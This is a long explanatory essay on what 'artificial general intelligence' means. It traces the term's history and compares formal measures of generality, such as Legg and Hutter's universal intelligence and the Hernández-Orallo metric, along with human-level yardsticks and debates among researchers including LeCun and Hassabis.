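# What "AGI" means: generality, human-level ability and agency in one term

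## Where the terms came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can. Several AI companies say they intend to build it, according to *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. People disagree about whether it already exists. The novelist Robin Sloan announced in January 2026 that AGI is here, because developers trained every earlier AI system for one particular purpose, and language models can now do more than they were trained for (reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) gives a much more demanding definition. It requires an AGI to be general-purpose, to be able to learn, edit its own code and "act autonomously", and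 to meet novel problems with strategies similar to or better than a human's. Sloan could be right about what language models can do, and they could still fall short of this definition.

The trouble is that people use the one word for three properties, which come apart easily in everyday cases.

Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do or learn to do. A pocket calculator can only do arithmetic, while a sixteen-year-old can also cook supper, write a letter of complaint and learn a new card game after two rounds.

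Level is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people. The calculator is better at long division than the sixteen-year-old or anyone else alive, while the sixteen-year-old may be mediocre at everything on the longer list. So we can't infer a system's breadth from a high level, and can infer little in the other direction.

Agency is the pursuit of goals through plans and actions over time. A courier with forty parcels shows more of it than a satellite navigation unit, which computes a route when the driver enters an address and then stops. The courier plans a round, changes the order of two streets when he finds a road closed, and comes back in the evening for the customer who was out. People often confuse agency with autonomy, which is how far a system is able, and allowed, to act without human direction. If the depot makes the courier phone in before every change of route,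 he loses autonomy but can still plan a round as well as before.

The older phrase "human-level AI" refers to a level of ability, but its meaning is indefinite without a list of tasks. "AGI" might add breadth, goals, or both to that idea. It might also be a newer label for the same thing, in which case the word "general" adds no support to an argument.

### Before the name

The goal of building AGI is about half a century older than the term. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where histories of the field usually begin, argued over what to call their work, and some wanted "complex information processing". The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarks that researchers adopted the phrase "artificial intelligence" quickly and without a formal definition. They hardly needed the word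 "general", because nobody was proposing a narrower kind of intelligence. John McCarthy's introduction to the workshop proposal put the use of human language on the agenda, and he thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, not of fast machines. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and handle office politics.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver was an early program with "general" in its name. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one, and it solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel do not count such puzzles as general problems, because the program learned nothing in solving them. They grant that any mind probably needs something like its method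 for planning. The program shows that a system can work towards goals and be called general while its range is small.

*Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2012 collection, lists the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project among the attempts that missed their original aims and made mainstream AI researchers wary of large ambitions. Researchers turned to problems in single domains. Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem. By the end of the century, researchers who still wanted to build a thinking machine could no longer make that clear by calling their work "AI".

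The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for a claim he wanted to attack, that a computer running the right program really understands and does not merely behave as though it did. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces sensible answers to questions he cannot read. Searle concluded that good performance does not establish understanding. In this sense, "strong AI" does not describe how many tasks a machine can do or how well it does them, and a machine that matched people at every job might still not understand anything.

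The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil nonetheless used "strong AI" to describe a system's performance. Proulx (2007), summarising an article by Goertzel, reports that Kurzweil contrasted "narrow AI" with a strong AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The phrase therefore had two unrelated meanings, and many readers still come across both.

McCarthy and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson used the plainer term "human-level AI" for the field's original target, a machine able to do what people can do. Nilsson tied this target to the jobs that people hold. Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who did more than anyone else to spread the term AGI, chose not to build on this literature. In an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he explains that the earlier discussions tended to tie the goal to a particular way of reaching it. He wanted a name for the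 goal that a logician, a neural-network researcher and a brain modeller could all accept.

### Gubrud in 1997, Legg in 2002

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Its main subject is the self-replicating molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds things, including copies of itself, molecule by molecule. Gubrud argued that rivals who owned such machines could multiply their arsenals within days, that each would be under pressure to move first, and that nuclear deterrence might fail. Late in the paper, he argued that artificial intelligence would speed up this process and could produce much the same dangers even if assemblers never worked.

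He wrote there that people limit industrial and military production. They get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. Computers had already taken over many particular kinds of work, and he used the word "general" to describe what was still missing, "a general replacement for the human brain". With such a replacement, he argued, a war machine could run itself, and its owners could order it into action without delay or resistance.

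Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence by whether systems could substitute for human intelligence. They must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He added that the systems need not copy the brain's design, be "conscious" (his quotation marks) or have any other competence that their application does not strictly need, so his definition does not depend on the answer to Searle's question.

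Gubrud expected real systems to develop through odd forms and to bypass human equivalence rather than pause at it. A computer that reasons as well as a person also works without breaks, has direct access to databases and calculating hardware, and can be copied without each copy needing twenty years of schooling. He concluded that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability". We can learn from the comparison with people when machines become substitutes for them, but not much about what the machines will be like.

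Gubrud's paper had no influence on the field that later took the name. Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters by researchers who still pursued broad machine intelligence, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he knew this title was too edgy, since narrow AI is also real AI, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel admits that he did not love the term but could find nothing better. Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to him a few years later.

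Documents from the time support this outline, with some complications. Yudkowsky (2002) marked his chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, as forthcoming in a book called "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", so the old title and the new phrase were used together for a while. Peter Voss, another contributor, has made a rival claim to the credit, telling the podcast host Camille Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. Voss was certainly using the term early, since his text from August 2002 discusses what "an AGI system" should be able to learn. It probably can't be settled now who wrote the words first, and the later arguments don't depend on it.

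The book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), took several more years. Goertzel remembers it coming out in 2005, but the publisher's record shows a hardcover date of 30 November 2006 and a copyright date of 2007. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin present the name as new, writing that this body of work had gone without one and that "in this book we christen it".

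Goertzel has said openly that he wanted a name to help attract money and collaborators for his own projects and to help other people's work on the subject prosper. After the first AGI workshop, held in Bethesda in 2006, he concluded that many AI researchers had ambitions in this area but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. The term "AGI" served partly to bring these researchers together, and they could use it without agreeing on a definition.

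### What the name was against

Pennachin and Goertzel were criticizing narrow AI, meaning systems that work in only one domain, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem-proving. They conceded that some of these programs were extremely successful, but objected to the assumption that solving isolated subproblems would add up to a mind. They thought the best way to build one faculty alone was often quite different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

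The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave Scientific American a similar account of the motive. She said that after Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, some researchers felt their colleagues had lost sight of the goal of building broadly capable machines, and "AGI" was an attempt to return to it. Wang reports that many in the community see AGI as the original AI, renamed because others had taken the old name for something else. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, told the magazine that the term worked as "a pejorative" because it divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those getting nowhere. She added that some of the supposedly trivial projects, including game-playing, later helped the whole field advance. I think this is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but the distinction between working in one domain and working in many still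 holds.

Goertzel had two objections to the existing phrase "strong AI". The first was that its natural opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insults people whose programs work. He notes, for example, that Deep Blue is a rather strong chess player. The second was that Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning. The word "general" was also attractive because it recalled the g factor, the general intelligence that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

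His objections to "human-level" matter more here, because they imply that the two terms differ. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) complained that the phrase sets the goal too low, since humans are not very intelligent compared with all possible minds. He also found it ambiguous, because he could understand "human-like" but not what it would mean for a radically non-human intelligence to be at a human level. On this view, the goal is generality, and comparison with humans is a poor way to measure it.

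Voss (2002) had gone further, treating generality as adaptability, the capacity to keep learning new abilities as goals and surroundings change. Generality in this sense comes in degrees, and the concept applies to "lower-level animal-like ability" as well as to the human kind. A machine that learned as flexibly as a dog would then have some general intelligence while falling far short of human level. With the older term, "human-level AI", one could say only what that machine is not, so the new term is more useful in this case at least.

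### Substitutes and selves

The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* says that the term is not fully well defined, but that "loosely speaking" it means systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve new ones. In the opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel similarly describe AGI as a program that solves problems across domains, "controls itself autonomously", and has its own thoughts, worries, feelings and predispositions.

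The two formulas in the 2007 book share little with Gubrud's wording beyond the demand for breadth. Gubrud compared his systems with the human brain and with people whose jobs they could take over. Neither formula from the book mentions human performance, although the same chapter later draws its list of desirable abilities from human psychology. Gubrud described systems that are "usable" and that "can be used", while Goertzel and Pennachin described systems that govern themselves. Gubrud also set consciousness aside as irrelevant, whereas the worries and feelings in the 2007 book sound much like consciousness, although the preface asks only for self-understanding.

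The difference affected how Pennachin and Goertzel judged real projects. Their chapter discusses Soar, a long-running program that Newell began as a model of human cognition in general. They write about it respectfully but criticize it because its makers did not build it to have "a real autonomy or self-understanding", and they call it a disembodied problem-solving tool. Such a tool would have met Gubrud's definition if it could run a factory and plan a battle, even if it had little sense of self.

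Gubrud's account still involves agency in the courier's sense, since running a mine means pursuing a goal for months and changing plans when the pump fails. But he did not require the machine to have its own goals, and his systems had military value because they would obey without resistance. Goertzel, by contrast, doubts even the word "artificial", because he sees AGI as more than building tools. Both conceptions survive in later definitions. METR's working definition, AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, is close to Gubrud's replacement test, while OpenAI's charter begins its definition with "highly autonomous systems".

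Even AGI researchers did not keep AGI separate from human-level ability, though Goertzel and Voss had good reasons for the separation. Pennachin and Goertzel write of "human-level AGI", where the adjective should add something to the term. In his 2007 talk, shortly after objecting to "human level AI", Goertzel predicted a renaissance of "AGI, or human level intelligence research". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap for the field, opens by announcing a path to "human-level artificial general intelligence (henceforth, AGI)". This definition makes human level part of what the abbreviation means, so a reader who meets "AGI" later on cannot tell whether the writer means breadth, human level or both.

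Two related terms are superintelligence and transformative AI. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at most or all cognitive tasks, so it extends the scale of ability beyond human level. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of the system's breadth, skill or goals.

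## What "general" could mean, and whether anything is general

If "general" only means "as broad as a person", AGI and human-level AI are nearly the same idea. The word adds a distinct meaning if breadth can be defined without mentioning people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of learning machines, made the most ambitious attempt at such a definition a few years after Legg suggested the name AGI.

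### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted to put people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale. An IQ score can't do this, because it only gives someone's place within a group of similar people. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into a single idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

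$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbol π stands for the agent whose intelligence the formula measures. The agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Its inner workings don't matter, so a person pressing buttons on a keyboard also counts as an agent.

The symbol μ stands for one environment, a rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. A good player guesses one head every time if the coins are fair, and changes the guess after some rounds if they turn out to be biased. The formula treats whatever it measures as goal-seeking,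 because every environment gives rewards.

V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how long the game lasts. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter avoid having to choose how to weigh early rewards against late ones by admitting only environments in which the rewards never add up to more than 1, however long the agent plays. The weighting is then part of each environment's definition.

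E is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. It contains chess and noughts and crosses, but also infinitely many environments that nobody would recognise as a task.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

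Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, because equal weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this one because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, as part of intelligence. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would get no credit.

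The sum of all these terms, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. It orders simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess carries little weight and the machine can do nothing else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has worked after each observation scores higher. Its score rises if the table covers a longer history, and rises again if it also looks two steps ahead. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent of Hutter's that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the best expected future. Legg and Hutter weren't sure where people belong. They thought a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain works on signals from human sense organs.

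So one can define generality without reference to people, but nobody can calculate the result. To find K, one would have to try every program shorter than the best one known and see whether any produces the environment. Some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones, so a program that has run for a year without result might still produce the answer or might run forever. For the same reason, nobody can build AIXI exactly.

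Legg and Hutter accept this and distinguish a definition from a test, comparing intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it contains no pattern that would let someone compress it. Nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians check for many. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could build an orderly sequence that passed. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't give a number for any system that people argue about.

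The weights are a more serious difficulty. K depends on the programming language used to write the programs. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But 20 extra bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. Someone who preferred different weights would rank agents differently, and no fact about the agents would show which ranking was right.

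A more important problem for separating the ideas within the term AGI is that Υ is a single number, so it merges breadth of ability with level of ability. An agent that collects half of the possible reward in every environment would have the same universal intelligence as one that collects all of it in environments carrying half the total weight and nothing elsewhere. Most people would call the first agent general but hesitate over the second.

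### Learning instead of doing

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he described it as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some scope of tasks, taking account of the system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). Priors are what evolution or a programmer built in. Experience is the practice the system has had, and the difficulty of generalising depends on how much the new tasks differ from those it practised.

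Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, one after ten million practice hands and the other after two hundred. They would get the same mark on a test of skill. The quick learner would score far higher on Chollet's measure, unless its programmer had already written the strategy into it. According to Krakauer's summary in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Chollet worries about ordinary tests because developers can achieve skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason.

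This definition separates learning from doing, which Υ does not, and it fits Peter Voss's older idea of generality as adaptability. But the phrase "a scope of tasks" leaves open which tasks count. A system could learn card games very efficiently and be unable to learn anything else. Chollet chooses tasks that people can learn and recommends measuring progress against human intelligence, which he grants is general only "in a limited sense". His account therefore still relies on people to determine how broad "general" is.

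### Success up to a level of difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) tried to separate breadth from level of ability. They observed that everyone is familiar with narrow experts, but few people consider the opposite case, an assistant that can do a wide range of tasks, but only simple ones. They call an agent fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, whether that level is high or low.

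Their method starts with a plot. Difficulty, h, runs along the bottom, and the curve ψ(h) gives the share of tasks of each difficulty that the agent solves. The agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. Its spread, S, measures how far the curve departs from a clean step that stays at 100% and then drops to zero:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

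Generality is 1/S. An agent with a perfect step has a spread of zero and infinite generality, even if its step comes very early.

In an invented example, three systems take a test covering arithmetic, spelling, map-reading and cookery, with the tasks in each subject spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10. System A solves every task up to difficulty 5 in all four subjects, and nothing harder. System B solves every arithmetic and spelling task, and nothing in the other two subjects. System C solves half the tasks in every subject, but its successes are unrelated to difficulty, so it may solve a very hard task and then fail a trivial one.

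| System | Scores by subject | Average | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50% | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| B | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

For A, the integral of h times ψ(h) is 12.5, so S is the square root of 25 − 25, which is 0. For B, which solves half the tasks at every difficulty, the integral is 25, so S is the square root of 50 − 25, which is 5. All three systems have the same average and the same capability. A is even across subjects and B is uneven, and A scores far higher on generality, as one would expect. But C is exactly as even across subjects as A, and it scores as low on generality as B.

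Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deliberately chose not to measure evenness across domains, because the result depends on how the tester sorts tasks into domains. They illustrate this with two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. One has fairly even scores, with a variance of 0.016, while the other has a variance of 0.203 and scores zero on two tasks. Taking item difficulty into account shows that the uneven agent reliably solves easy items and fails hard ones, while the even agent fails every item of one kind, easy or hard. The grouping into tasks had hidden that failure and made the even agent look more general.

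Real data show that capability and generality can vary separately. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 perceptual mazes to 496 people and found a correlation of only 0.03 between the two. About 13% of the participants did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. On a test of completing letter series, taken by 48 people and 12 computer programs, two programs that look for arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern but missed simple ones that didn't. On a different benchmark, simple reinforcement-learning programs, which learn from reward by trial and error, matched people in capability and were more general. That result reflects a steeper curve on one set of tasks, and it would be odd to conclude from it that the programs have broader minds than people.

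The metric therefore needs a set of tasks and a scale of difficulty, but it needs no comparison with people. Testers can derive difficulty from the task itself, for example from the size of a maze, or from how many test-takers fail. If those test-takers are human, the scale is itself based on human performance. Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, so a system that solves everything "easy" on a machine's scale may look erratic on a human one.

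### What factor analysis finds

Psychologists used "general intelligence" long before the AI field did, to mean the g factor, which Charles Spearman inferred in 1904 from correlations between test scores. Factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis are ways to calculate a weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. In people this total is g, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to the research that Krakauer reviews. The g factors from test batteries that different psychologists built independently correlate above 0.95.

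The correlations between test scores are robust, but researchers dispute their cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations would also appear if each test drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. In that case g would be a useful summary of a mind with no central general ability.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied the same method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. His table covers 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 58% of the cells empty. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap for robust comparison, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, the first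 component accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for under 7%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, with 591 models and 12 benchmarks, found about 66%.

On this evidence, language models have a stronger general factor than people do, but Krakauer himself gives reasons to be careful with that comparison. People in a psychological study are a sample from a natural population, whereas each language model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones. Later models are better than early ones at everything, which is enough to raise the correlations. The models also share much of their training text, and companies tune them to known benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 100 for the general factor, Llama 2 from July 2023 scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58 and OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024 scores 100, so a good part of the factor is probably progress over time.

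The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from repeating the analysis period by period with four benchmarks. The first component accounts for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models released after that. Krakauer reads this as the beginning of specialisation, as companies began to train models for long chains of reasoning, but says the samples are too small to confirm it. Scores from four models can have at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then, and a test on which all the models score about the same can't correlate strongly with the others.

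More data could settle whether the factor is weakening, but it would not show how general any single model is. A g factor describes how the members of a population differ from one another, whereas AGI is supposed to be a property of one system. If we tested fifty pocket calculators of varying quality on addition, multiplication and long division, the good ones would do well on all three tests and the bad ones badly on all three. A single factor would explain nearly all the variation in their scores, yet none of them could do anything except arithmetic. Individuals can also be general when their population has no strong common factor. In the maze study, no single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variance, but some of the participants were very general on the metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues.

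### The case that nothing is general

Some critics say that the search for a definition was bound to fail because generality does not exist. They often cite the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved its best-known version in 1997, for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. They showed that any two search methods, even blind search and a highly sophisticated one, perform equally well on average across all possible problems on a given finite set of candidate solutions. The result assumes that every problem counts equally and that neither method checks the same candidate twice.

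A similar result holds for learning. Suppose someone walks down a corridor, tries two doors and finds both locked. The third door may be locked or open, and if both possibilities count equally, neither guess is better than the other. Experience with the first two doors does not help predict the third unless there is some reason to think that doors in a corridor resemble each other.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, state the theorem more loosely. They write that no general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem, and conclude that a definition of AGI covering every computable task is not feasible. Their version is true, but it leaves out the condition that every problem counts equally, and their argument depends on that condition. Nearly all mathematically possible problems are noise, in which knowing one part doesn't help you predict another,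 whereas the real world has regularities. The weights in Υ break the condition too, which is why a table-keeping learner can score above an agent that acts at random. The theorem shows that every learner needs assumptions about its world, but not that those assumptions must be narrow.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and made large gains because it was designed and trained for that one task. This is a good reason to expect specialists to win at their specialities. But the argument depends on each task needing its own supply of energy, and many tasks share their requirements. A child who learns to read doesn't have to learn to read again for history and for chemistry. Goldfeder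 and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks have a common structure and hurts when they compete. Besides, a general system doesn't have to be the best at anything, just as the sixteen-year-old can cook, write letters and learn card games without being the best at any of them.

LeCun gave his own counting argument in an interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each is either on or off, the visual part of the brain receives a pattern of a million bits. LeCun considers every possible way of sorting these patterns into "yes" and "no". Two fibres give 4 patterns and 16 ways of sorting them, and n fibres give 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) ways. A million fibres therefore give 2^(2^1,000,000) ways. (In the interview LeCun gave 2^1,000,000, which is only the number of patterns.) A brain can compute only a vanishingly small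 fraction of these sortings, so LeCun calls people "ridiculously specialized". He argues that they feel general because they can't imagine the tasks they can't grasp.

The corrected calculation is right, but by its standard no physical device could ever be general. A device with N bits of adjustable memory has at most 2^N settings, so it can compute at most 2^N different functions. It would need 2^1,000,000 bits to be able to compute all of LeCun's functions. That number has more than 300,000 digits, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A thermostat and a physicist both compute a negligible fraction of the functions, so this standard is no use for deciding whether one machine is broader than another.

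In his other, more telling example from the interview, LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is confident that the child would never see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to near neighbours, which suits a world where neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. The scrambling would separate the signals from those points. This is only a thought experiment, but it identifies a particular assumption built into the brain and a task on which that assumption would fail.

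Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point with chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player in history, yet ordinary programs beat him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. They propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new.

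The replacement definition from Goldfeder and colleagues keeps most of what it was meant to remove. It still requires breadth, and "any task humans can do" sets the minimum. It also depends on which non-human tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that they have not defined usefulness precisely. They object much more to calling such a range "general" than to the idea of a wide range.

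Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more careful version of the same objection. In his formal account, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined unless it specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution for weighting them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of computing power, memory, time and data. If someone demands success on every task, the list includes problems that no algorithm can solve. If they restrict the list to make success possible, the meaning of "general" depends entirely on which tasks remain.

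The requirement is reasonable, and even Υ meets it, since its distribution is the set of weights based on program length. Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy a system's status as an AGI. This is a problem for yes-or-no definitions, because if a system must pass 90% of tasks and passes exactly 90%, a slight shift of weight towards the tasks it fails disqualifies it. Degrees of generality are much less sensitive to such shifts. When scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average score by at most 0.01. His argument is therefore a reason to ask how broad a system is on a given set of tasks, rather than whether it is an AGI.

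### Universal, general and more general

LeCun repeated his view on a podcast in late 2025, saying that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that the phrase really refers to the human level. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that December, calling this "just plain incorrect" and accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Hassabis granted the practical point of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He uses "general" to mean that the architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers both human brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers train once and then adapt to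 many uses) to be approximate Turing machines, which can run any program.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and that under those limits they handle only a sliver of the possible problems. By LeCun's count nothing is general, but the ability to run any program given unlimited memory and time is far too broad a standard, since a programmable pocket calculator would meet it. Being able to run any program is also different from learning, which means finding the right program through experience.

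Hassabis's other argument is better. LeCun had pointed out how badly people play chess. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. On this view, a system is more general the further it can get from the tasks that shaped it. People have got very far with no important change to the brain, and it seems fair to call that generality even if a cheap program can beat all of them at chess.

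One can also accept most of what LeCun says and still use the word "general", if generality is a matter of degree. "Tall" is a useful word even though no one is infinitely tall. Humans and chimpanzees are both specialised apes, with brains tuned to life on land among their own kind, and neither could cope with LeCun's scrambled optic nerve. But people can learn surgery, navigation, accountancy and the violin, and chimpanzees can't. Humans are therefore much more general than chimpanzees, though neither species is fully general.

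Any comparison of breadth is relative to some list of tasks, which is Majumdar's point again. People drew up this list, and one that consisted mostly of climbing and swinging through trees would favour the chimpanzee. The human advantage would survive most changes to the list, though, because it lies in learning things that no ancestor ever did. A lead across many different lists is about as much as "general" can mean. This reading also fits Voss's view that animals and machines far below human level can have some degree of generality.

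### General but weak

If generality comes in degrees and doesn't depend on level of ability, a system might be very general and not very good at anything. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an October 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Google AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the large language models of the time were already general, though flawed. The essay compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but was already a general-purpose machine. Later computers kept this generality and improved on ENIAC's speed and memory.

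Goldfeder and colleagues mention the essay as a symptom of confusion about the term, but it is at least consistent. Like Robin Sloan's announcement, it relies on the contrast with single-purpose systems. Engineers would have had to modify Deep Blue if the rules of chess had changed, whereas a language model from 2023 would attempt a sonnet, a tax question, a translation or a short program. If "general" refers to the number of different kinds of task a system can attempt, these models were far broader than anything before them, even if their sonnets were mediocre.

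The claim is less secure on the metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. A general but weak system, like system A, should solve nearly all the easy tasks and few of the hard ones. The models of 2023 were more like system C, at least on a human scale of difficulty, because they could draft a contract and then miscount the letters in a word. They had a wide range, but users could not rely on them across it, even for simple tasks. Whether they were "general" depends on whether the word means having some success at many kinds of task or being reliable at all of them up to some level of difficulty.

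Hassabis also seems to treat generality and level as separate, although he doesn't draw the same conclusion about AGI. In December 2025 he counted foundation models among the approximate Turing machines that can in principle learn anything. The next month, as Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. He needed the adjective "human-level" because an AGI in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense can be worse than a competent adult at almost everything it tries. An employer who learned that such an AGI existed would therefore not know whether it could do anybody's job.

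## Human level as a yardstick

Majumdar objects to "human-level intelligence" much as he does to "AGI", because the phrase doesn't specify the tasks, how to combine the results, the resources or which humans to compare the machine with. He is right about the phrase on its own, although asking whether a machine is as good as a person sounds more definite than asking whether it is general. An employer would probably ask the first question when considering whether a machine could take over a job. Researchers can make "human-level" as definite as any other test result by specifying all four points, but they specify them differently.

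### Which people, which tasks, what help

Suppose a machine plays the violin better than 30% of violinists. It is below human level compared with the typical violinist, but far above it compared with all adults, most of whom can't play.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", uses the first kind of comparison, measuring a system against adults who have the skill in question. It would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. But it doesn't always follow this rule. It places the image generator DALL-E 2 at the level of the top 10% of skilled adults because its pictures are better than most people could draw, which compares it with everybody.

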